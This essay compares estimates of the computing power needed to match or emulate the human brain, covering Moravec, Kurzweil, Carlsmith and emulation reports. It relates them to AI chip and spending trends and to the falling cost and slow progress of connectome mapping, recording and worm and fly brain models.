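Moravec's first estimate of the brain's computing power was cruder than the one he became known for. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls working on computer vision in the early 1970s and finding the mainframe hopelessly slow. He compared the number of switching operations in the brain with switching in computer circuits and arrived at about 10^12 operations per second. The computers available to AI researchers performed only about a million until around 1990, so the estimate seemed horribly pessimistic to people. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

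In the mid-1980s Moravec tried a different method. He looked for a piece of nervous tissue whose job was well understood and for which programmers had written something equivalent, and he chose the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. The retina detects light, but it also picks out edges and motion before it sends anything to the brain. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* gives the steps:

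1. About a million nerve fibers leave the retina. Each reports on one patch of the image, signaling differences in brightness across the patch or over time, so one image yields a million detections of edges or motion.
2. The retina gets through about ten images a second, which makes ten million detections.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection.
4. Matching the retina therefore takes 10,000,000 × 100, or 10^9, instructions per second.

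Moravec scaled his estimate for the retina up to the whole brain in two ways. In his book *Mind Children*, he used the number of neurons, treated the brain as equivalent to 10,000 retinas, and arrived at 10^13 operations per second. In a later book, *Robot*, he used volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which raised his estimate to 10^14. With the first figure, he expected a $10,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020 or 2030. With the second, he expected a $1,000 computer to do so by about 2030. The second prediction requires a hundred times as much computing per dollar, but the date hardly changed because data from the 1990s showed costs falling faster than before.

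This method is attractive because it doesn't require knowing what goes on inside a neuron. It estimates the tissue's computing power from a program that does the same job. But the 100 instructions cover only what researchers know the retina does, and a program that reproduced everything it does could need more. Scaling up is riskier still, because it assumes that a cubic centimeter of brain takes as much computing to match as a cubic centimeter of retina, and for most of the brain there is no equivalent program to check this against.

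### Counting synapses

Kurzweil estimates the brain's computing power by multiplying the number of neurons by the number of connections per neuron and the calculations per second per connection. This gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, or roughly 10^16. The method doesn't require knowing what any part of the brain is for.

The least certain input is the 200 calculations per second at each connection. If a synapse calculates only when a signal arrives, and signals arrive about once a second on average, the total falls to 10^14, Moravec's later figure. If each signal also takes ten arithmetic operations to process, the total rises to 10^15. Kurzweil's thousandfold reduction for programs that don't model individual cells would lower the original total to 2 × 10^13, close to Moravec's first figure, though he took the size of that reduction partly from Moravec.

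### Carlsmith's four methods

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report he wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The report compares four ways of estimating the computing power needed.

The mechanistic method estimates how much computing it would take to model the brain's machinery in enough detail to reproduce its performance on tasks. It is similar to synapse counting but more careful, and gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds this range plausible and relies on it most.

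The functional method, which Moravec used, starts with the computing power needed to approximate one part of the brain with an artificial system and scales it up to the whole brain. Besides the retina, Carlsmith considers the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. He gives these estimates less weight because researchers are unsure what the visual cortex does and because the retina differs from the rest of the brain. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells imply estimates above the mechanistic range, but he treats them as very weak evidence.

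The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a result in physics, to set an upper limit on the brain's computing power. The principle gives the least energy that any system must spend to erase one bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. One FLOP consists of many simpler logical steps, so the limit in FLOP/s should be lower. A system can in principle compute without erasing anything, and Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but he thinks the computing power needed to match the brain is unlikely to exceed the method's bounds.

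The communication method, which he discusses only briefly, uses the amount of information that brain cells can send one another as a clue to how much they compute.

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. Both estimates assume the right software, which he says "may be very hard to create." They also describe how much computing would be enough, and the minimum could be far lower, because the most efficient way to perform a task may not resemble the brain's.

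Experts disagree about these numbers partly because they start from different assumptions. Some start with simple models of neurons, which have had some success, and want evidence that more detail is necessary. Others want evidence that a model can safely leave out any of the cell's biological complexity. Neuroscientists don't yet have much evidence of either kind, so an expert's estimate depends largely on their starting assumption. Carlsmith also warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward lower figures.

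### Doing the brain's tasks and copying its biology

All these estimates are for matching what the brain can do. Estimates for copying a brain are usually much higher, because the copy has to reproduce the internal causes of behavior as well as the behavior. Moravec's program finds an edge in 100 instructions, but an emulation of the retina would have to calculate the state of every cell involved, moment by moment, to find the same edge.

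Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimate the computing power needed for two kinds of brain model. The simpler one treats each neuron as a single point that adds up incoming current and fires when it reaches a threshold. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments and tracks the channels that let charged particles through its membrane. One of their scenarios for the human brain requires about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 14,000 times Carlsmith's central figure.

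Such models need much of their computing power because they typically update every neuron and synapse every tenth of a millisecond, whether or not anything has happened there. With Kurzweil's figure of 100 trillion synapses, that means 10^18 synapse updates per second, which at around ten operations each already requires about 10^19 operations per second. If a synapse receives one signal a second, 9,999 of its 10,000 updates do almost nothing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that programs which calculate only when a signal arrives would cut the requirement by a few orders of magnitude (factors of ten). However, these programs work poorly for some neuron models and lose their advantage when many cells are firing at once.

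So even the emulation figure depends heavily on programming. The true requirement could also be higher, because both models leave out the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole groups of neurons and the lasting changes in synapses that would let the emulation form new memories. Nobody knows how much of this biology matters. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that emulating a human brain would take between 10^15 and 10^30 FLOP/s, depending on the level of detail, and in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still called the requirements "radically uncertain."

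In an essay on Edge, Moravec argued that reproducing the brain's functions in larger blocks than edge detectors would need less computing, but that efficient programs would be harder to find. A very abstract program might run on the computers of the day, as McCarthy's side believed, but finding it might take geniuses lifetimes of work. An emulator, at the other extreme, needs enormous computing power but doesn't require its builders to understand thought.

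### How far the date moves

The emulation figure of 1.4 × 10^19 is 1.4 million times Moravec's 10^13, a gap of about 20 doublings. Closing it would take some 31 years if computing power doubles every 18 months, or 41 years if it doubles every two years. Forecasters who agree on the hardware record could therefore still differ by decades on when computers will match the brain, depending on which estimate they use.

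Kurzweil expected a thousandfold error to cause a ten-year delay, but with two-year doublings the delay would be twenty years. Sandberg and Bostrom's full range covers about 50 doublings, which would take a century at that rate.

The estimates of 10^13 and 1.4 × 10^19 measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake, even though their midpoint on a logarithmic scale happens to be about 10^16, near Kurzweil's figure. A forecaster who expects engineers to write or train a program that does what people do should use the estimates for tasks, and one who expects them to copy a brain should use the estimates for emulation. Kurzweil mainly expected engineers to learn principles from the brain, so his forecast belongs with the lower estimates.

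### Today's chips and data centers

Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that first sold widely in 2023, can perform 1,979 trillion (about 2 × 10^15) operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, where 110,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips have the computing power of 278,000 H100s. One GB200 can therefore perform about 5 × 10^15 operations per second. The whole site can perform about 2.2 × 10^21 operations per second, more than any other AI data center, and cost an estimated $35.8 billion.

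| Estimate | Operations per second | GB200 chips needed | How many times over Colossus 2 could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, by neuron count | 10^13 | 1/500 | 220 million |
| Moravec, by volume | 10^14 | 1/50 | 22 million |
| Carlsmith, central figure | 10^15 | 1/5 | 2.2 million |
| Kurzweil | 2 × 10^16 | 4 | 110,000 |
| Carlsmith, top of the mechanistic range | 10^17 | 20 | 22,000 |
| Zanichelli and colleagues, one emulation scenario | 1.4 × 10^19 | 2,800 | 160 |
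| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | 200,000 | 2 |

These are peak speeds on low-precision numbers, and real programs run slower. The emulation figure is based on 16-bit numbers, which such chips process at about half the speed, so its last two entries should be nearer 5,600 chips and 80 times. That error is a factor of two, far smaller than the gaps in the table.

Besides processing speed, a brain-sized program needs to store its data and move it between chips, and here hardware has improved much more slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues cite figures showing that peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while the rate at which chips can read from memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the rate at which they can exchange data by 1.4. At those rates, processing speed doubles in about 15 months, memory speed in three years and the speed of links between chips in four.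 Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes just to store the strengths of its synapses. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program recomputed the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. A predicted date for brain emulation is therefore probably too early if it is based on FLOP/s alone.

Hardware has already passed the task estimates. A single chip exceeds Carlsmith's central figure, and large machines exceeded his entire mechanistic range when he published it. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer could perform about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020. Supercomputers had passed Moravec's 10^13 by the early 2000s, and human-level AI did not follow. Further doublings therefore can't be used to predict when whatever else human-level AI requires will arrive. To predict a date from hardware, a forecaster has to argue that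 the brain needs more computing than these estimates suggest, that the machine has to be cheap, or that building an intelligent program takes far more computing than running one.

### Better chips, more chips and more money

Several measures of AI computing are growing, and a forecast can go wrong by extending the wrong one. Kurzweil's curve for $1,000 of computing tracks price-performance, the amount of computing that a fixed sum buys. Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years (with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 2.3 years). An older Epoch AI study of graphics processors found a doubling every 2.5 years overall and every 2.1 years for those used in machine learning. These rates are all much slower than the one-year doubling that Kurzweil saw in 2001.

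A longer comparison gives almost the same rate. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as powerful. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much computing power, a little over five doublings in nine years. Growth has been uneven, though. Price-performance rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then about doubled in a year as a new generation of chips took over, so a trend line fitted to either period alone would have been very misleading.

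At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on AI chips bought about 1.8 × 10^14 8-bit operations per second, which is above both of Moravec's figures. If that number doubles every 1.7 years, $1,000 would buy Carlsmith's 10^15 around 2030, Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 around 2037, and enough for the emulation scenario some time in the 2050s. These estimates leave out the cost of electricity and the rest of the computer. Kurzweil's own curve had $1,000 reaching his figure around 2023 because it assumed faster doubling.

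The total computing power the industry sells has grown much faster. In Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You (October 2026) found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

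Growth in the total computing power sold has come more from higher spending than from better chips. If the total grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much each year, spending must be growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year. The gap is larger in Epoch AI's sales table. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, price-performance rose about 2.5 times, while quarterly spending on the chips in the table rose sixteenfold, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion.

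The largest machines have grown in the same way. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computing used to train the most notable AI models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, mainly because companies built larger systems. The size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, though Epoch AI expects no data center meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

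Growth from spending can stop without any engineering problem if investors lose confidence, lenders raise their rates or the companies run short of cash. Epoch AI compared what Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle spend on equipment and buildings with the cash their businesses bring in. The spending was growing about 70% a year and the cash about 23%, and on those trends spending overtakes cash around the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing their spending. All five remain profitable, so this doesn't mean that growth is about to end. Oracle had already passed the crossover point by June 2026, while Microsoft was on course to reach it in 2028. Investors have not lost confidence either. The Next Web (2026) reported that Wall Street's forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in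 January to about $730 billion in July.

Even so, spending can't keep growing 70% a year for long. Starting from $730 billion, five more years at that rate would bring annual spending to more than $10 trillion, about a third of what the whole US economy produces in a year. If spending stopped rising, the computing power sold each quarter would double every 1.7 years instead of every nine months. A forecast that extends the recent growth in total computing power for a decade therefore assumes that buyers will keep spending vastly more, whereas a forecast based on price-performance assumes only continued engineering progress, which also has limits but has a much longer record.

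FLOP/s may also understate recent progress. Jason Li of Epoch AI (November 2026) found that the world's capacity for running AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. His index also accounts for memory and communication between chips, which limit large brain models too.

### What computing power does by itself

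Yudkowsky and other critics put little weight on these curves, partly because a fast computer does nothing without a program. Moravec's answer to this objection, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), is that progress in software depends on hardware, and that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get access to faster machines. As early as 1974, he had imagined using a giant computer to evolve the algorithms that nobody knew how to write.

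His evidence came from robotics. For about 35 years, until around 1990, researchers used computers that performed a million instructions per second, and robots made little progress. In the 1990s computing power rose a hundredfold, and robots began to do things such as driving long distances at speed. Better ideas may also have contributed, since researchers had had decades to develop them. But if ideas had been the main obstacle, one would expect robots to have improved more during the years when computing power stayed flat.

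Machine learning makes the reply much stronger, because there researchers use computing to produce the program. Carlsmith notes that training turns computing power and data "into software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make." His example is ResNet-152, a neural network that recognizes objects in photographs. It takes about 10^10 operations to classify one image, and took about 10^19 to train. On the machines of Moravec's early career, which ran a million instructions per second, the training would have lasted some 300,000 years. One GB200 at full speed could do it in about half an hour. A researcher who had the right idea in 1980 could not have confirmed it, but one today could test it and several others in a morning.

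Cheap computing therefore helps people find algorithms as well as run them, and critics who treat hardware and software as unrelated are mistaken. But the reply also undermines the simple version of the forecast. Training ResNet-152 took a billion times as much computing as using it once, so matching the brain's operations per second is only weak evidence that anyone can afford to train a program that does what the brain does. A forecast needs to estimate the cost of the whole search, including the failed attempts. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, later built a forecast around training costs. A count of synapses isn't enough to estimate these costs, because they also depend on how efficiently the training method learns.

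## How fast brain mapping is advancing

Kurzweil's plan relies on brain scanning, and anyone who hopes to copy a brain depends on it even more. He described scanning as doubling in speed and cost-effectiveness every year. Researchers have finished connectomes for a worm and a fruit fly, and mapping a neuron now costs far less than it did in 1986. But the cost has fallen much more slowly than Kurzweil's rate implies, and estimates of when a human brain will be mapped vary widely depending on how one interprets the record.

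### How researchers make a connectome

The thinnest nerve fibers are about 50 nanometers wide (a nanometer is a millionth of a millimeter), and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometers across. Ordinary light microscopes blur together objects less than about 250 nanometers apart, so researchers have made nearly all connectomes with electron microscopes, which use beams of electrons instead of light.

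The mapping process destroys the brain. Researchers preserve its structure with chemicals, take it out, stain it with heavy metals so that the cell membranes show up, and cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick. They image every slice, and software aligns the images. Other software follows each neuron from one slice to the next to build its three-dimensional shape, and marks the synapses.

People then check and correct the shapes, a step called proofreading, because the software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces (a split error) or joins parts of different neurons (a merge error). Even rare errors do a lot of damage. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that a fiber one millimeter long runs through about 50,000 images, and a mistake in any of them can attach the rest of the fiber to the wrong cell.

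The first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain took more than a decade. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Unveil the First-Ever Complete Map of an Adult Fruit Fly's Brain*, Davi Bock's team at the Janelia Research Campus hardened the brain of a female fly in 2013. By 2018 they had cut it into 7,050 slices and taken 21 million pictures. Software then traced the neurons, and scientists and volunteers made more than 3 million corrections by hand, according to Cosmic Log's *Scientists map a fruit fly's brain and are thinking ahead* (2024). That is about 22 corrections for each of the fly's 139,255 neurons.

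### The maps so far

In 1986, John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues in Cambridge, England, published the first connectome, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which is about a millimeter long. The project took 15 years, partly because the team's computer, which had only 64 kilobytes of memory, wasn't powerful enough. They instead traced the neurons with colored pens on printed photographs, and they combined slices from several worms into one map.

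The fly maps came more than thirty years later. *A connectomics milestone* (2026), by Google researchers Januszewski and Jain, describes the largest, which covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly. Google's software traced the neurons. The nerve cord is the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so scientists can use this map to follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. According to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*, the team cut the tissue into 66 pieces and ran seven electron microscopes for a year. The microscopes scanned the surface of each piece repeatedly, and between scans the team shaved off a layer about one ten-thousandth as thick as a human hair. The map appeared in *Cell* in September 2026, although HHMI Janelia had announced it in October 2025 in *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system*.

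| Year | Tissue | Neurons | Synaptic connections | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Worm, whole nervous system | 300 | about 5,000 | Traced by hand |
| 2020 | Female fly, half the brain | 25,000 | 21 million | Done |
| 2024 | Female fly, whole brain | 139,255 | 54.5 million | Done |
| 2024 | Human cortex, 1 cubic millimeter | 16,000 | 150 million | 104 cells |
| 2025 | Mouse visual cortex, 1 cubic millimeter | 120,000 | 523 million | About 1,700 neurons |
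| 2026 | Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | 125 million | Done |

The female fruit fly's brain had 54.5 million connections, according to Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly's brain*.

The mammal samples are much less finished than the flies, though they look comparable in this table. The cubic millimeter of mouse cortex is about 0.2% of a mouse's brain, and researchers have proofread only one or two percent of its neurons. The human sample is less than a millionth of a brain. Both samples consist mostly of images and wiring that software has traced but people haven't checked.

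No vertebrate brain had a finished map as of September 2026. The closest is that of the larval zebrafish, which is small and transparent enough for researchers to watch its brain at work before they slice it. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one fish while it performed tasks, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. Max Schons, a physician who led the emulation report with Zanichelli, described the project in his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer* and expected the full connectome that year. In September, Januszewski and Jain still called the fully proofread map "upcoming," though their team had released a preliminary version of the combined recording and wiring data.

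The mouse projects are still mapping only parts of the brain. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced $150 million over five years for 11 projects to develop tools for mapping whole brains. The larger projects each aim to map 10 cubic millimeters, or two to three percent of a mouse brain. One of them, a $33 million project led by Harvard, seems to have been affected by changes to NIH funding in early 2025, but the technical work appears to have continued without that support. Another, at the Allen Institute in Seattle, plans to use two microscopes with 91 electron beams each. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain on the same five-year schedule would take 40 to 50 such microscopes.

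### Why neurons in mammals cost more

Schons says a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. A mouse neuron is larger and has far more branches. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, but its brain has 10,000 times the volume, so there is roughly 20 times as much tissue to image and trace for each neuron.

Proofreading the female fly's neurons at 20 to 30 minutes each would take one person about 23 to 35 working years. The 70 million neurons of a mouse, at 40 hours each, would take 1.4 million working years. This would cost $28 billion at $10 an hour, the wage that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced proofreaders. Both mouse estimates are probably too high, because the 40-hour figure is for pyramidal cells, which have some of the finest and most extensive branches in the cortex, and many other neurons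 are easier.

The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, published its own estimate for mapping a mouse brain in 2023. As Schons reports it, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron, and the whole job could take 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the same study only for a proofreading cost of "upwards of $1 billion," so these numbers are best treated as rough. By any of these estimates, human labor makes up most of the cost, and a faster microscope would hardly reduce the total.

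### Ways to cut the cost

The cheapest way to reduce proofreading would be software that makes fewer mistakes. Google's PATHFINDER system proposes many ways of joining fragments into neurons. A separate neural network has learned from thousands of verified neurons how real ones branch and curve. It scores each proposal and rejects the implausible ones. Google reported that proofreading went 84 times as fast on high-quality images.

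Schons puts PATHFINDER's speed at 67,200 cubic micrometers of tissue an hour. If these are hours of a proofreader's time, a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimeters would take about 7.4 million hours, which would cost $74 million at $10 an hour. Without the 84-fold gain, the same calculation gives $6.2 billion, close to the low end of the Wellcome estimate. So a gain of this size would cut proofreading from most of the budget to well under half of it. But nobody has proofread a whole brain at that speed, and damaged or missing slices in the images would slow the work. Januszewski, who helped develop PATHFINDER, wrote with Jain in September 2026 that even a fly's brain still takes years of human effort to verify and annotate.

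Expansion microscopy could make imaging cheaper by letting researchers use light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel and add water, and the gel swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly in every direction. If the tissue grows sixteenfold in each dimension, two points 20 nanometers apart end up 320 nanometers apart, which is far enough for a light microscope to separate them. In 2025 a team used this method, with an ordinary laboratory microscope, to trace neurons in mouse cortex about as accurately as people do from electron microscope images. The tissue also keeps its proteins, so researchers can stain particular ones to identify the type of synapse, which electron microscopes rarely show.

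The problem is that the light microscope is slow. The team took six and a half hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimeter. At that rate, one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, compared with about 80 years for one of the 91-beam electron microscopes. But large electron microscopes cost up to $10 million, and a laboratory could buy many light microscopes for that price. Faster light microscopes also already exist for coarser images.

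Molecular barcodes could make neurons easier to trace. E11 Bio, a nonprofit, uses viruses to carry the genes for 18 distinctive proteins into brain tissue. Each neuron makes its own combination of these proteins, which researchers identify by staining the expanded tissue in several rounds. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2^18, or about 262,000, possible barcodes. When a slice is missing or damaged, software can use the barcodes to match the pieces of a neuron on either side, even across a gap of hundreds of micrometers.

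Barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as a single stain did in a hundredth of a cubic millimeter of mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory. A mouse has far more neurons than there are barcodes, so many neurons would share one, but software can usually tell them apart by position. Getting a barcode into every cell is a bigger difficulty. Zanichelli and colleagues mention a virus that reaches 5 to 20% of brain cells when injected into the bloodstream, and a neuron without a barcode still has to be traced by its shape.

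Schons thinks these three advances together make a mouse map possible in about five years for $100 million, although elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions. The higher figure seems safer, because Wellcome estimated that imaging alone would cost at least $200 million. Even if proofreading were free, the total would not fall to $100 million unless expansion microscopy also made imaging much cheaper.

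### What the cost trend predicts

Forecasters can project a falling cost the way they project rising computing power, by counting halvings instead of doublings.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent zebrafish maps cost roughly $100 per neuron. The cost fell 165-fold from 1986 to 2025, halving about every 5.3 years.

A short companion to the report *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) assumes a budget of $100 billion for mapping a human brain. That is huge for a scientific project, but only about a seventh of what Wall Street expected companies to invest in AI in 2026. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, so the budget works out to $1.16 per neuron. Cutting the cost per neuron from $100 to $1.16 would take another 6.4 halvings, or 34 years at the old pace, which means reaching it in about 2059.

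Yet a chart in the same companion shows the cost falling to about $1 by 2030, which would bring a human map within the budget almost thirty years earlier. The cost would have to halve every nine months to reach that level, seven times as fast as it did between 1986 and 2025.

| Cost per neuron in 2025 | Halving time | Budget for a human map | Year the budget is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 9 months | $100 billion | 2030 |
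| $1,000 | 9 months | $100 billion | 2032 |
| $100 | 5.3 years | $100 billion | 2059 |
| $1,000 | 5.3 years | $100 billion | 2077 |
| $100 | 5.3 years | $10 billion | 2077 |
| $100 | 5.3 years | $1 billion | 2094 |

The rows that start at $1,000 use Schons's figure for proofreading alone in rodents. This is the better starting point because human neurons are more like a mouse's than a zebrafish larva's. Starting there adds 18 years at the slow pace. The choice of animal hardly matters at the fast pace, because the cost falls tenfold in two and a half years.

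The slow pace is weak evidence about the future because it is calculated from only two projects, on different animals. Some of the fall in the cost per neuron also came from mapping a bigger brain rather than from better methods. At $16,500 each, the worm's 300 neurons cost about $5 million in total, while a fly's brain at $100 a neuron would cost about $14 million. The total roughly tripled while the number of neurons rose more than 400-fold. Any project has to pay for microscopes, software and staff before it maps a single neuron, and a larger project divides those costs among more neurons.

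Other measures of progress depend just as much on the starting year. The largest finished map grew from 300 neurons in 1986 to 166,700 in 2025, doubling every 4.3 years. At that rate, the first human map would arrive around 2106. But between 2020, when researchers had mapped half a fly's brain, and 2025, the record doubled every 1.8 years, which would put the first human map at 2060. Neither date is a serious forecast. The recent rate reflects a few laboratories finishing maps of fly brains that they had worked on for years, and the next brain they finish may well be another small one.

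Zanichelli and colleagues themselves warn that a "precise historical trendline" for tracing methods is "not currently feasible," because published results differ in image quality, computing power and the kind of neuron involved. They want laboratories to report standard measures, such as errors or hours of labor per cubic micrometer, which would also remove the distortion from comparing worms with mice.

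The fast pace is more believable for proofreading than for a whole human map. Once proofreading is cheap, the main cost is imaging, which rises with brain volume. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's. At Wellcome's prices, imaging alone would cost $480 billion to $720 billion, several times the $100 billion budget. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that finishing the imaging within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. Without compression, the images would fill at least 2 zettabytes (2 × 10^21 bytes), compared with about 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025. Compression can shrink such images as much as 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace, so storage is probably the easiest of these problems. Providing the microscopes is harder, because even if the price per neuron falls to $1 by 2030, somebody still has to build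 and run the facility.

None of this fits Kurzweil's account very well. If the cost had halved every year from 1986, it would have reached $1 by 2000. He expected complete maps of the human brain this decade, which has four years left, and Januszewski and Jain say that mapping one is not yet possible. A map of a mouse brain in the 2030s looks plausible if PATHFINDER or barcodes work as well on a whole brain as they have on samples, but a human map will probably take much longer.

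### Recording neurons at work

A connectome shows how neurons connect but not what they do, so modeling a brain also requires recordings from a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the number of neurons researchers can record at once has doubled roughly every five years, and faster since optical methods became the main approach. Electrodes can now record several thousand neurons at once, and optical methods can record up to a million in a mouse's cortex.

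The optical figure comes from calcium imaging. Researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when calcium rushes in, which happens when the neuron fires, and film the brain through a window in the skull. The glow fades slowly, and the microscope usually takes one to 30 images a second, so for many kinds of neuron the separate electrical pulses, or spikes, blur together in the recording. Electrodes record every spike, but only from cells close to them. Voltage imaging, which uses proteins that respond directly to a neuron's electrical state, can record spikes in tens of thousands of zebrafish neurons, though usually for just a few minutes before the light damages the cells.

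Nobody has recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at the same time. Calcium imaging has covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and about half of the neurons in the worm C. elegans. The worm recordings are incomplete even though the animal has only 300 neurons and its wiring diagram has existed since 1986. Schons explains that a crawling worm bends and twists so quickly that software loses track of which cell is which.

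Schons calculates that a full recording of a mouse brain would need 14 billion measurements a second, from 70 million neurons sampled 200 times each. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the capacity to acquire data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, it would take almost 60 years to reach a full mouse recording from a starting point of a million neurons sampled once a second. If those neurons were sampled ten times a second at the start, it would take about 45 years.

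Even the slow extrapolation may be too optimistic for recording from living brains. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can't see single cells more than about 1.5 millimeters down, and nobody has a good way around this in a living mouse. A living brain also has to be recorded all at once without killing it, whereas a dead one can be preserved in a freezer or a gel and imaged over as long a period as necessary. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect maps of large brains to be far ahead of recordings from them, and hope that researchers will learn to predict a neuron's behavior from its structure.

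### What the maps leave out

The cost trend measures only how much brain structure can be mapped per dollar. Electron microscope images show where two neurons touch, but they contain very little information about which chemical a neuron releases, which receptors the receiving cell has, or how the channels in its membrane are distributed. All of these affect whether a signal excites the next neuron, and how strongly. Electron microscopes also tend to miss gap junctions, direct electrical links between neurons that are only about two nanometers across.

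Researchers can recover some of this. One team measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged the same synapses with an electron microscope and found that larger synapses were reliably stronger. Expansion microscopy can show about 20 proteins in one piece of tissue. But hundreds of signaling molecules act in the brain, some of them far from the synapse that released them, and Schons concedes that an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of molecular labels rather than a few. If so, a map good enough to copy a brain could become more expensive even as wiring diagrams get cheaper.

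A map also shows only one animal's brain at one moment. Synapses can change within minutes, fibers can regrow over days or weeks, and even genetically identical worms differ in some of their connections. To model learning, researchers would need to know the rules by which the wiring changes, and finding those rules may require comparing several brains.

Someone who only wants to learn principles from the brain might find the important ones in a fly's brain, which researchers have already mapped, or in a few cubic millimeters of mouse cortex. This approach therefore depends little on when a human connectome becomes affordable.

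## What working models built from brain maps have shown

To turn a connectome into a working model, researchers have to add equations for how a neuron responds, a strength for every connection, and a way to feed in signals and produce behavior. Teams have done this for the worm and the fruit fly, and for a mouse's cortex using statistics in place of a complete map. If a model behaves like the animal, either the wiring or the additions may be responsible. A good check is to scramble the wiring, leave everything else unchanged and run the model again.

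### The worm

Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* for forty years, but nobody has fully copied the animal, which suggests that a map is not enough. OpenWorm, an open-source project begun in 2011, aims to simulate the whole worm. Its members have modeled the nervous system and a muscular body that moves through simulated fluid, but they have not built a simulated nervous system that gives the body a real worm's range of behavior.

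The most advanced worm model is probably BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. They took the connections among 136 neurons from the connectome. It didn't include the strengths of those connections, so they adjusted the strengths until the simulated neurons' activity rose and fell together roughly as it does in recordings from real worms. According to *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of models that join a nervous system to a body, the simulated worm zigzags toward an attractive target, as real worms do. But the model doesn't represent any particular worm, and unlike real worms it can't learn, because its connection strengths stay fixed while it runs.

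The worm is hard to model partly because its wiring is a poor guide to how signals travel. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, note that signals measured in worms spread differently than the anatomy predicts. One likely reason is that some signaling chemicals drift between neurons that share no synapse.

Progress may also have been slow because so little effort has gone into it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating the brain of any animal. The worm's record shows that a finished map can exist for decades before anyone has a faithful model. But with so few people working on the problem, it doesn't show that emulation is impossible, or even that it would take long with serious funding.

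### A fly brain with one adjustable number

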